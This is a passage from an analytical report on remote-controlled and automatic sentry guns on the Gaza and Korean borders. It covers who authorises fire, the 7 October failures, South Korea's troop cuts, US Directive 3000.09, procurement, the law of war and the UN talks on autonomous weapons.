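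The damage varied along the boundary. A lookout at Kerem Shalom, farther south, told Rotlevy and colleagues that her team went on directing troops with the cameras that still worked. At Nahal Oz, the operators themselves soon came under attack. According to *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025), about 65 gunmen had reached the base by 6:45. At 7:09 the lookouts began to abandon their positions because attackers were at the entrance to the command post, which left nobody to operate any guns that still worked.

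### Automatic fire on 7 October

The case for automatic fire is stronger in Gaza than in Korea, because the attack was real and time was short. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that one lookout spotted the first squad at 6:31 and another reported an explosion at the fence at 6:33. Under the 2010 procedure, approval could take nearly two minutes and one console controlled several guns, whereas automatic guns could all have fired at once.

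The guns might have killed more of the first attackers if the sector commander had been able to switch them to automatic fire at 6:31, when he announced that infiltrators were crossing. Hardly any Israeli soldiers would have been in the line of fire at first, because commanders had told the morning patrol to stay away from the fence.

The habit of asking permission slowed some soldiers. Twenty minutes into the attack, a mortar commander was still requesting permission to fire, according to Ynet. But no account describes the remote guns standing idle while someone waited for approval, and Shoval's detailed summary of the army inquiry does not mention the guns. The known causes of their failure are physical, such as smashed cameras, which would prevent a gun from aiming either remotely or automatically.

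The guns were also outnumbered. If there were about 20, as the earlier reports suggest, each would have had to deal with an average of almost six of the 114 breaches. The army had planned for a worst case of about 70 attackers coming from two places, but about 5,000 came, according to Ynet.

An automatic gun that survived would soon have endangered Israelis. One infantryman told the BBC that his unit drove to the fence and found trucks still breaking through, so both sides were quickly in the same place. An Israeli drone arrived shortly before 8:00 but was slow to attack because soldiers were hard to tell from gunmen. A gun that identified targets by heat, movement and location would have had the same problem, but would have fired anyway.

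According to Shoval, gunmen began taking captives from the base at about 10:00. Helicopter pilots saw a Humvee that gunmen had stolen from the base but did not attack it because they suspected captured soldiers were inside. A gun set to fire at anyone crossing the fence would have fired whether or not captives were present. Automatic fire might therefore have helped for the first few minutes, would have made no difference once a gun was disabled, and could have killed Israelis later in the morning.

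A different automatic weapon, a turret that could detect and shoot down small drones, might have been more useful, because the threat to the towers came from above and their guns faced people on the ground. It might have kept some cameras and guns working for longer, with much less risk of killing the wrong person. It would still have had to cope with snipers and with drones arriving at many towers at once.

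### The soldiers behind the gun

When South Korea's gun failed in 2020, there were no serious consequences, largely because the guard post was full of soldiers. They moved a K-3 machine gun to a new position and fired it within nine minutes of the last failed repair. Nahal Oz had much less backup. Its watchtowers were empty, its machine guns were locked in storage, and one soldier guarded the gate, according to Ynet. About half the usual force was present because it was a weekend and a holiday.

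The army's inquiry found that confidence in the barrier had led commanders to station fewer troops along the border, Ynet reported. The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also said that intelligence had relied on technology at the expense of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. The remote guns were only one part of the barrier, so the shortage of troops cannot be blamed on them alone.

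After South Korea's planned cuts to its border guard, fewer soldiers will be close enough to carry another weapon into position if a remote gun fails. Extra guns would help when a fault affects only one gun, such as a worn pin, but guns that share a power supply or control room, or are exposed to the same drones, can easily fail together.

No army appears to have published how often its remote guns fail. In these accounts, South Korean soldiers tried to use one in an exchange of fire only once, at Cheorwon, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence about reliability, since even a gun that works 95% of the time has a 5% chance of failing on its first use. The Gaza guns had fired many times before 2023, but the Israeli army has not released a count of those shots or any malfunctions.

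Almost everything known about these failures comes from the armies involved. The exceptions are the UN Command's inquiry, the survivors' testimony and the footage that Hamas chose to release. The Korean timeline became public only after criticism, and it covers a morning when shots had already crossed the border. If a pin had broken during an uneventful test, it would probably never have made the news.

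## How armies, makers and buyers decide who may fire

Neither South Korea nor Israel has publicly responded to these failures by letting its guns fire automatically. South Korea is instead preparing to guard the same border with about a quarter as many soldiers. Its published plans describe what the software will watch, but not who will give the order to fire.

### South Korea's plan for 6,000 guards

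On 7 April 2026, the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, explained the cut by noting that about 118,000 boys were born in South Korea in 2023. He said this would give the armed forces only about 160,000 people to draw on, according to Dong-Ilbo's *병력 6000명-AI로 지킨다는 휴전선… “北 기습 막기엔 역부족”* (2026). He wants to reduce outpost guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. Yun (2026) reported in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* that soldiers who leave the fence will move to rear bases and come forward in an emergency.

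On 19 October the army told parliament that the first units dedicated to guarding outposts will start work on 1 October 2027 in the 5th and 22nd Divisions, where it first installed its AI cameras. Each corps will later get a guard brigade, and the combat units behind the outposts will stop taking turns at the fence and train instead, Oh reported. The army expects to finish an AI system for controlling border operations by 2033. The year before, it had promised an AI control platform for the border by 2030, according to Shin Dae-won's *육·해·공군, 국감 제시한 미래상 AI & 유무인복합*. If these are the same project, the army has pushed back its completion by three years.

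The army is mostly testing systems that watch and patrol. Four-legged robots walk steep ground near the fence while soldiers control them from the rear, and software analyses the pictures from cameras and heat sensors. But the plans the army presented at a briefing in April 2026, described in Oh's *GOP 철책 대신 AI·로봇… 육군, 유·무인 복합전투체계 전면 전환*, also had AI identifying threats and proposing the best response. If the screen already recommends firing, the operator is in much the same position as the volunteers who reversed their own judgment when a robot disagreed.

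The October plan also adds weapons: drones that destroy themselves in an attack, a counter-drone system and a fixed remote fire-control system. The word "remote" suggests that an operator will fire the fixed system. But Oh's report does not mention who would approve a shot, and neither do two others on the same briefing, Segye Ilbo's *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* and VOA's *한국 육군, GOP 경비여단 창설 계획. 최전방 경계작전 일원화 위해*.

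No South Korean official appears to have said publicly who will authorise fire under the new system. When Ahn visited the 5th Division in August, he told soldiers to respond to incidents firmly and as if by conditioned reflex, according to Oh. He evidently expected soldiers to go on using the weapons, but acting by reflex is hard to reconcile with an operator's duty to check whether the figure on the screen is a farmer. Spider's Web wrote that humans will keep the most important decisions, but cited no official.

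### Whether 6,000 guards are enough to approve every shot

A smaller guard force does not by itself require automatic fire. A force of 6,000 guards along 248 km would have 24 per kilometre, compared with 89 today. If they worked in three shifts, about eight per kilometre would be on duty at any time.

The army would need 230 turrets to line the DMZ if each had to recognise a person and not just detect one. With an operator and a commander for every gun and three shifts a day, that would take 1,380 people (230 × 2 × 3), or 23% of the reduced force. If each crew looked after four guns, it would take about 345, or 6%. The real numbers would be higher, because these leave out holidays, training and hilly ground. Still, approving shots takes far fewer soldiers than patrolling a fence and watching screens, which South Korea has said it will automate.

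The shortage would matter in a large attack, when all four of a crew's guns might have targets at once. Korean critics of the plan are thinking of such an attack. A retired general who once commanded a front-line division told Dong-A Ilbo that the new system can watch a wide area with few soldiers but could not stop a surprise assault by North Korea, which is much stronger than Hamas. After the October 2023 attack on Israel, Kim Seung-kyum, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told parliament that Israel's failure began with overconfidence in its surveillance technology.

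Both men were talking about whether the border would hold, not who fires. But if they are right, the plan creates the conditions in which a commander would most want an automatic mode.

### A choice with little public debate

OhmyNews is one of the few Korean outlets to have asked who or what controls the trigger. Its columnist recalls that in 2010 Stars and Stripes asked the defence ministry whether it had put killer robots in the DMZ. The ministry was Samsung Techwin's customer and could have answered, but according to the columnist, a spokesman referred the question to the company.

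The columnist has since asked people in the military field why nobody debated the gun, and says they always reply that South Korea has to catch up in AI and that exceptions for defence are unavoidable. The country's general AI law exempts defence, and a proposed defence AI law would mostly relax regulation. In 2007 the government drafted a charter of robot ethics that would have barred robots from injuring people, but never adopted it.

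The column states as fact that the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode, but this has not been established. Its complaint about debate is still valid, because the 2026 plans don't address firing either. Parliament has at least heard the army's plans at its annual audits, and newspapers have argued about the troop numbers.

### Other pressures on the decision

Staffing is the best-documented reason for automating border defence, but armies and makers have also acted on other concerns. The table lists a recorded decision for each concern.

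| Pressure | Decision | Effect on who fires | Did the decision-maker give this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | South Korea cuts outpost guards to 6,000 | None announced; software takes over watching | Yes |
| Reaction time | Pentagon speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons, September 2026 | None; rules on use stay the same | Yes |
| Reliability | DoDAAM adds safeguards to the Super aEgis II | The turret can wait for a human command | Yes, according to press accounts |
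| Blame | A US Senate committee drafts rules on autonomous weapons, June 2026 | People would keep ultimate responsibility | Yes, in the draft |
| Exports | DoDAAM keeps automatic modes alongside the new one | The buyer can choose | No |
| Escalation | South Korea's 1st Corps keeps its K-6 guns unloaded | A soldier has to load the gun first | No |

The Pentagon decision shows how strong the argument from speed has become for counter-drone weapons. Pete Hegseth's memo of 28 September told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Using a counter-drone turret against people would be a different use,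 so the bar on repeat reviews should not apply.

Blame is a harder motive to trace, because an army is unlikely to write down that it wants somebody to hold responsible. The Senate committee's draft comes closest to addressing it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets and would create a central database of failures and near misses. Such records could protect an operator as well as convict one. Without them, an army can keep a person in the loop and blame that person for a death, even if they had only a few seconds to judge a grey shape.

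Cautious export buyers want a gun that waits for a person's approval before firing, while others may pay for one that can fire without it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If so, a company may call a machine "autonomous" in a brochure and say in an interview that the same machine has a "man in the loop", in both cases to help sell it.

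Politicians as well as armies worry about escalation. In a June letter, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, and that the host country might then restrict American bases or flights. A border gun would be a tempting target for such a trick, because a decoy that drew automatic fire across the demarcation line would make South Korea look like the aggressor.

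### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has published far more detailed rules than South Korea or Israel. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the US armed forces but not Customs and Border Protection, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The directive would therefore not cover a sentry gun that the border agency bought.

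The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track them and time the shot. A gun like the SMASH Hopper, whose computer times a shot the soldier has ordered, would count as semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human input. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

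The directive lets an operator select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, and not a general class. An order to fire at anyone who crosses a line tonight looks like it covers a general class. An army might still argue that the commander who gave the order had selected the targets in advance, because the Pentagon has never explained how tightly defined a group must be, as Just Security complains.

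Designers must build weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after software changes. They must also test any new operating state separately, presumably including a newly added automatic mode.

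American commanders must use a weapon in line with its testing, its approval and its operators' training. They may not modify it into something that needs senior approval without getting that approval. On paper, then, an officer could not make a remote-controlled gun fire automatically without that approval, even if the change took only a few lines of code.

That approval comes in two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must agree. The table shows how these rules apply to border weapons.

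| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Remote gun with no automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun whose computer times a shot the operator has ordered | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun with both kinds of mode, like the Super aEgis II | Autonomous | Yes, but see below |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous | No |
| The same turret set to fire at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
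| Automatic gun that fires sponge rounds at people | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for defending fixed sites is narrow. It covers only operator-supervised weapons defending sites with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Most importantly, the targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment and not people, so a turret may skip the review if it shoots at drones but not if it shoots at the people who launched them.

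The directive allows weapons that fire automatically at people if the three officials approve them. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review.

The main rules of the Pentagon's directive require a review for guns with both semi-autonomous and automatic modes, but the flow chart at the back lets a weapon through if the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. A buyer of something like the Super aEgis II could promise never to use the automatic modes and argue that no review was necessary. The main rules are the better guide to what the Pentagon meant, but an outsider cannot check a promise of this kind.

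### How well the Pentagon follows its own rules

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which weapons have been through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

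For an October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after delivery. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten approved posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

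Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, not the directive. But the directive requires AI weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, so the survey is a reason to doubt that the directive's requirements are all met in practice.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The directive dates from 2012, and the 2023 version was still in force when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The president signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the rules described above may have changed.

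The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though it also says AI systems should be reliable and controllable. It does not mention removing the senior review or the limits on targeting people. American diplomacy has moved towards fewer restrictions. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reported that the two countries got a human check on targets removed from a draft at the UN talks.

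Congress may limit what a rewrite can change. The Senate committee's draft would make the existing review a legal requirement and spell out what human judgment requires, including a way to supervise and stop the weapon. The House committee's version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

### Israeli assurances and the evidence for them

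Israel does not appear to have published an equivalent of the US directive, so outsiders have to infer its policy from remarks about particular weapons. These remarks are fairly consistent. The army has said that people control the firing of the Gaza towers, the West Bank turrets and the Jaguar vehicle, and Smart Shooter has said the same of its turrets.

Reporters' visits to the control rooms and a lookout's testimony about 7 October 2023 are good evidence that these assurances hold for the Gaza towers. There is no comparable account from anyone who operated the West Bank turrets or the crane guns. A journalist's report of "pre-programmed scenarios" is evidence against the assurances about the Jaguar.

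Makers have seldom put a policy on human control in writing. In *Slippery Slope*, a report for the Dutch peace group PAX, Slijper (2019) asked 50 arms companies how they kept humans in control. PAX rated four as following best practice and 30 as being of high concern, including Rafael, Elbit and Israel Aerospace Industries. It recorded no policy from Rafael, DoDAAM or Hanwha, which had taken over Samsung's gun business. These three companies accounted for all the sentry gun models that Boulanin and Verbruggen had counted two years earlier.

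PAX helped to found the campaign against killer robots, so a company may ignore its letters for reasons unrelated to its products. Still, one company in the survey reported a policy against developing any system able to fire without human intervention, which shows that a written commitment was possible.

### Who sets the mode in practice

The maker decides whether to build an automatic mode and whether to sell it. DoDAAM sells one with the Super aEgis II, while Israel Aerospace Industries reportedly did not offer one for its armed vehicle.

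The buyer decides whether to accept what the maker offers. Its procurement office writes the requirements and can ask for a gun with no automatic mode, or for a switch in the firing circuit. Once the gun is on its tower, a commander can choose only among the modes it has, and the operator usually works in the mode the commander orders.

Sometimes only policy limits what a weapon may do on its own. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has advertised it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. If both descriptions are accurate, the drone's users have less freedom than its technology allows, and a change in policy alone could give them more.

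American policy is also moving control from makers to buyers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it, as Liang describes. The June memorandum goes further and is meant to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on. If that applied to a sentry gun, the maker could not keep a lock on automatic fire that only its own engineers could open, but the government could still order a lock and control it itself.

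### Contracts and tests

In February 2026, SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, published *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), which examines how armies are speeding up their purchases of AI. Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement can put promises about responsible use into practice, but only if governments deliberately set it up to do so. They recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers. PEACEMOMO, a Korean peace group, has translated the report into Korean as *군사 인공지능의 책임 있는 조달*.

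The recommendation suits border guns well, because "a human decides" is too vague to test. Besides requiring a firing switch and a log of mode changes, a contract could name who may change the mode and oblige the maker to repeat the tests after each software update. An inspector could then fail a gun that did not comply, and the maker would not get paid.

Writing such clauses takes expertise. SIPRI points to a shortage of people in today's armed forces who understand AI, and to new suppliers such as start-ups. In October 2025, South Korea's arms-buying agency gave a seven-person office the job of shaping AI policy for weapons, initially for six months, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea accelerates AI Push in next-generation weapons programs*. The agency expects to finish a set of test sites, including one for autonomous ground robots, only in the early 2030s, about when the army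 wants its AI border system to be complete.

### Documents and sellers

The documents are most informative about general rules. Anyone can read the US directive and the memorandum that ordered its revision, and the South Korean army presented its plans to parliament. None of them shows how a particular border gun is set, and no public contract for a sentry gun seems to specify its firing mode.

Nearly all the information about individual guns comes from the people who sell or use them. The assurances from DoDAAM, Samsung and Smart Shooter all rest on what the companies told journalists. A company may exaggerate its gun's abilities in a brochure and play them down to a journalist.

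The requirements for South Korea's fixed remote fire-control system would be more useful than another interview, because they should show whether the system has to wait for an operator before each shot. Members of parliament could ask the army about this at the next audit without making it disclose where the guns will stand.

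## The law on automatic fire in a closed border zone

A defence ministry must obey international law regardless of the terms of its contracts. No treaty deals specifically with automatic sentry guns, so two older bodies of law determine when they may fire. Humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs attacks in an armed conflict. Human rights law governs policing and continues to apply in wartime. One can permit shooting a person at a border fence when the other forbids it.

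### Soldiers' rules and police rules

In an armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who threatens nobody at that moment. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the main duties that protect everyone else: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Harm is disproportionate if the attacker expects it to be excessive compared with the military gain. Attackers must also spare anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. South Korea has joined the protocol, but Israel and the United States have not.

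Police rules on force depend on what a person is doing. Under the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), officers may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should normally identify themselves, warn the person and allow time for a response. Neither crossing a border illegally nor wearing a foreign uniform is enough to justify a shot.

In a war, guards may shoot an enemy soldier who is walking 600 metres from a fence with a rifle on his back. If the guards are policing the border and see a man doing the same, they have to wait, because he isn't yet threatening anyone's life.

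Police rules apply on the US-Mexico border. Even Alexander Velez-Green, who defends the use of automatic guns in Korea, thinks an automatic gun would do more harm than good on this border, because most people who cross it are not a military threat.

Gaza is in an armed conflict, but law-enforcement rules can still matter there. When Israel's Supreme Court considered the shooting of protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018, the government argued that these rules covered the riots, even though they took place during an armed conflict. Different rules may therefore apply to a gunman and an unarmed protester standing a few metres apart.

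Korea is harder to classify. The 1953 armistice stopped the fighting, but no peace treaty followed, and people often say that the two Koreas are still technically at war. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein has argued that an armistice like Korea's ends a war rather than suspending it. If he is right, a guard who sees a lone person on a quiet night should follow police rules, and the law of war applies only if fighting breaks out again. Leaving a gun in automatic mode could then be lawful during an attack but unlawful an hour before it.

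The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, warns in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that weapons that fire automatically at people, if anyone develops them, risk being used in law enforcement. Such use would likely break human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort.

### The argument from an empty zone

A gun that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians might still be lawful in a place where there are no civilians for it to hit. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt made this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), using the example of an attack on tanks in a remote desert.

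Velez-Green applies similar reasoning to the DMZ. He accepts that the sensors cannot recognise civilians, but writes that the zone is so heavily fortified that it has none in it. Most refugees from North Korea travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. Guards can therefore reasonably presume that anyone within the gun's range is a combatant.

Civilians live in the Korean Demilitarized Zone and sometimes enter it unexpectedly, so the legal case for automatic fire there cannot rest on their absence. Daeseong-dong, a South Korean farming village of fewer than 200 people, lies inside the southern half of the zone. An army could keep its automatic guns away from the village, but other civilians appear in less predictable places. In July 2025, a North Korean civilian crossed the Military Demarcation Line, which runs through the middle of the zone. According to South Korea's Joint Chiefs of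 Staff, soldiers took about 20 hours to bring him to safety. He hid for much of that time, and on a thermal camera he would have looked much like an infiltrator moving south at night.

Soldiers also cross by mistake. In June 2024, groups of 20 or more North Korean soldiers, some carrying pickaxes, crossed the line while working in the zone. The South broadcast warnings and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back. The Joint Chiefs judged the crossings accidental. South Korean soldiers have also worked in the zone, including teams that began clearing mines at Arrowhead Ridge in 2018.

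| Person in the gun's zone | Under the law of war | Under police rules |
|---|---|---|
| Armed infiltrator | Guards may shoot | Only if he threatens life and nothing else will stop him |
| North Korean soldier coming to defect | Guards may shoot until he clearly surrenders | Guards may not shoot unless he threatens life |
| Lost civilian or farmer | Guards may not shoot | Guards may not shoot |
| North Korean soldiers who stray over the line while clearing mines | Guards may shoot if the two sides are fighting | Guards may not shoot unless they threaten life |
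| Wounded soldier who cannot fight | Guards may not shoot | Guards may not shoot |

A defecting soldier is difficult even for a human guard to judge. Until he signals that he is surrendering, the law of war lets South Korea treat him like any other enemy soldier. Once he does, an automatic gun has to detect the signal, and nobody has published a test showing that any sentry gun can. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that automatically target people would not create a significant risk to civilians, the wounded and those surrendering.

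Most publicly known cases of North Koreans reaching the southern side on foot in recent years were defections. Going by those cases, someone who walks up to the southern fence in peacetime is more likely to be escaping than attacking, though Velez-Green presumes the opposite.

Armies sometimes kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law, and very few civilians enter the DMZ, but the law still requires feasible precautions. Having an operator look at the picture is an easy one, since someone who needs six minutes to walk 500 metres leaves plenty of time for it. The legal case for automatic fire is much stronger during a mass assault, when operators cannot check every figure and a stray farmer is less likely to be among them.

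### Could automatic guns prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that sentry guns would make war in Korea less likely, although campaigners often warn that robots will make war more likely by reducing the losses it brings. He reasons that leaders start wars when they expect to gain something and have a good chance of success, so a stronger defence makes them less willing to attack. Guns that need an operator's approval to fire would make the defence stronger than soldiers alone, because guns don't tire. Guns that can fire without approval, with an operator able to stop them, would strengthen it further, because waves of attackers at several points could overwhelm people who have to approve each shot. Seoul is only 35 miles (56 km) south of the zone, so the first line would have to hold until reinforcements arrived.

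To show that the guns are for defence, he also proposes fixing them in place, limiting their range and having states agree on how to verify their use.

The guns probably contribute little to deterrence. The SGR-A1 could reportedly hit targets up to 800 metres away, but an invasion would likely begin with artillery fired from many kilometres away, and turrets at known positions would be early targets. North Korea also has to consider the rest of the South Korean army and its American ally. The guns would matter more against raids by a few people, but in those cases operators usually have time to approve a shot.

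An automatic gun could also cause the fighting it is meant to prevent. If one had fired on the soldiers with pickaxes in June 2024, it might have killed 20 people who had lost their way. Velez-Green concedes that an operator probably could not save the first innocent people a gun fired at, but argues that the operator could still prevent a massacre by shutting the gun down, with a signal or at the machine. Even so, the first deaths might be enough for the North to retaliate.

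Deterring an invasion doesn't require automatic fire in peacetime. North Korea would have nearly the same reason to hesitate if it knew that the South could switch its guns to automatic fire once an attack began. Velez-Green's argument therefore supports having a wartime mode much more strongly than it supports using that mode in peacetime.

### Brehm's analysis of an automatic sentry

In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), Maya Brehm, a lawyer then at the Geneva Academy, examined what both bodies of law would require of people who use a hypothetical automatic sentry to guard an area.

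She concluded that in policing, a person must be actively involved each time the weapon uses force. In combat, she would let people leave more to the machine, but they must limit each attack in space and time, and check often enough to notice changes and adjust. On this view, an army could not switch on a gun in November and leave it until spring, but a commander would have a much better case for activating it for an hour over a field where an assault was under way.

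Others read the law of war as less demanding. Schmitt's desert example suggests a commander can make the necessary judgment before the weapon is launched. In September 2026, Turkey told UN delegates that "control" and "human judgment" should not be read to require constant direct control over a weapon, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Turkey also said the terms create no legal standards beyond existing law.

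Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If switching on the gun at dusk begins a single attack that lasts until dawn, the commander has to judge the risk to civilians only once, from what he knows at dusk. If every burst is a separate attack, somebody has to make that judgment again when a figure appears at 3 a.m. Brehm's requirement of regular checks falls between these two readings and is more convincing for a border, where nobody can predict at dusk who will come.

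The objections barely weaken her conclusion about policing. Under police rules, the decision to fire depends on whether the particular person threatens a life at that moment, and a commander cannot judge that hours in advance.

### How an automatic gun resembles a landmine

An automatic gun, like a landmine, is triggered by its victim. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines defines them as mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A sentry gun does not explode, so the ban does not cover it. South Korea, North Korea, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty in any case.

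A sentry gun is in some ways less dangerous than a landmine. A soldier can switch it off, watch through its camera and have it issue a warning. It also stops working when its power fails, whereas a buried mine can kill a child decades after a war. But an ordinary blast mine explodes only once, injuring whoever steps on it, while a machine gun can hit people hundreds of metres away and keep firing until its ammunition runs out.

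Mine law already contains a distinction much like the one between remote and automatic fire. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty allows its members to use a Claymore, a small directional mine that sprays steel balls, if a soldier sets it off by command, but bans its use with a tripwire. States could write a similar rule for sentry guns.

Mine law also has a version of the closed-zone argument. South Korea, Israel and the United States have all joined the amended mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Under the protocol, an army that lays long-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand must put them in a marked area, have soldiers monitor it, and keep civilians out with fences or other means, rather than just declare the area closed.

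If the same standard applied to guns, the DMZ would only partly meet it. South Korea can keep its own citizens out with fences and checkpoints along the southern edge, but it can't control who enters from the north, the direction its guns face.

### What the armistice allows

The armistice restricts weapons inside the DMZ and shooting across it. It required both armies to withdraw from the zone. Each side may have up to 1,000 people there at a time for civil administration and relief. The Military Armistice Commission, a joint body of the two sides, decides what arms the civil police may carry, and anyone else needs its permission to carry arms. An early agreement limited the police to pistols and non-automatic rifles.

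Neither side has kept to these limits. South Korean media reported in 2014 that the UN Command had approved heavier weapons for the South's posts after the North brought in its own. The K-6 at the guard post in Cheorwon is far heavier than anything the early agreement allowed. In practice, then, placing a sentry gun inside the zone would depend less on the 1953 wording than on the UN Command's permission.

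The armistice's ban on shooting is harder to get around than its limits on weapons. It forbids any hostile act "within, from, or against the demilitarized zone". An army can avoid the weapons limits by placing its gun just outside the southern edge, but a shot from there into the zone could still be a violation. After the exchange of fire in May 2020, the UN Command applied the ban strictly, faulting the South's return fire as well as the North's shots.

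An automatic gun set to return fire could therefore cause a violation before any officer knew about it. The Command's findings carry no penalty, and the armistice does not remove a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. But it is hard to describe four rounds hitting a wall as an attack that leaves no time for a human decision.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

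On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding list of elements for a possible future instrument. The elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgment. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreement "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

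Several delegations regretted what the group had cut to reach agreement. Ireland listed predictability, reliability, traceability, ethical considerations and the legal review of modified weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was cut.

Support for negotiations is much wider outside the consensus process. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, which called for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China was among the nine states that abstained.

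The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers, such as campaign groups and the European Union, in the debate. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations.

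Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both are right, because the group must now produce an instrument, no longer just a list of elements, but any member can still refuse to make it binding.

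Before the conference, Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI warned against treating a treaty as the only kind of success. Blanchard reports in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers also value political declarations and guidance on existing law, because these can influence how states behave. A political declaration would suit guns on a fixed border. Two neighbours could promise to keep a person in the loop in peacetime, though each would struggle to verify the settings on the other's guns.

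### What the text would mean for a sentry gun

The September elements describe autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted its report that a weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. The Super aEgis II would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while it waits for an operator, because it also has automatic modes. This is stricter than the flow chart in the US directive, which could exempt such a gun from senior review. A gun that never had an automatic mode would not count. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether a gun counts if only its maker can unlock its automatic mode.

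Like the US directive, the chair distinguished between a particular group of targets that soldiers have identified and a category from which the machine selects targets. A gun ordered to fire at anyone who enters the DMZ would therefore be an autonomous weapon, even with an operator watching.

Being on the list does not make a gun illegal. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, proposes that states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also proposes that they be able to deactivate the weapon in time and guard against automation bias.

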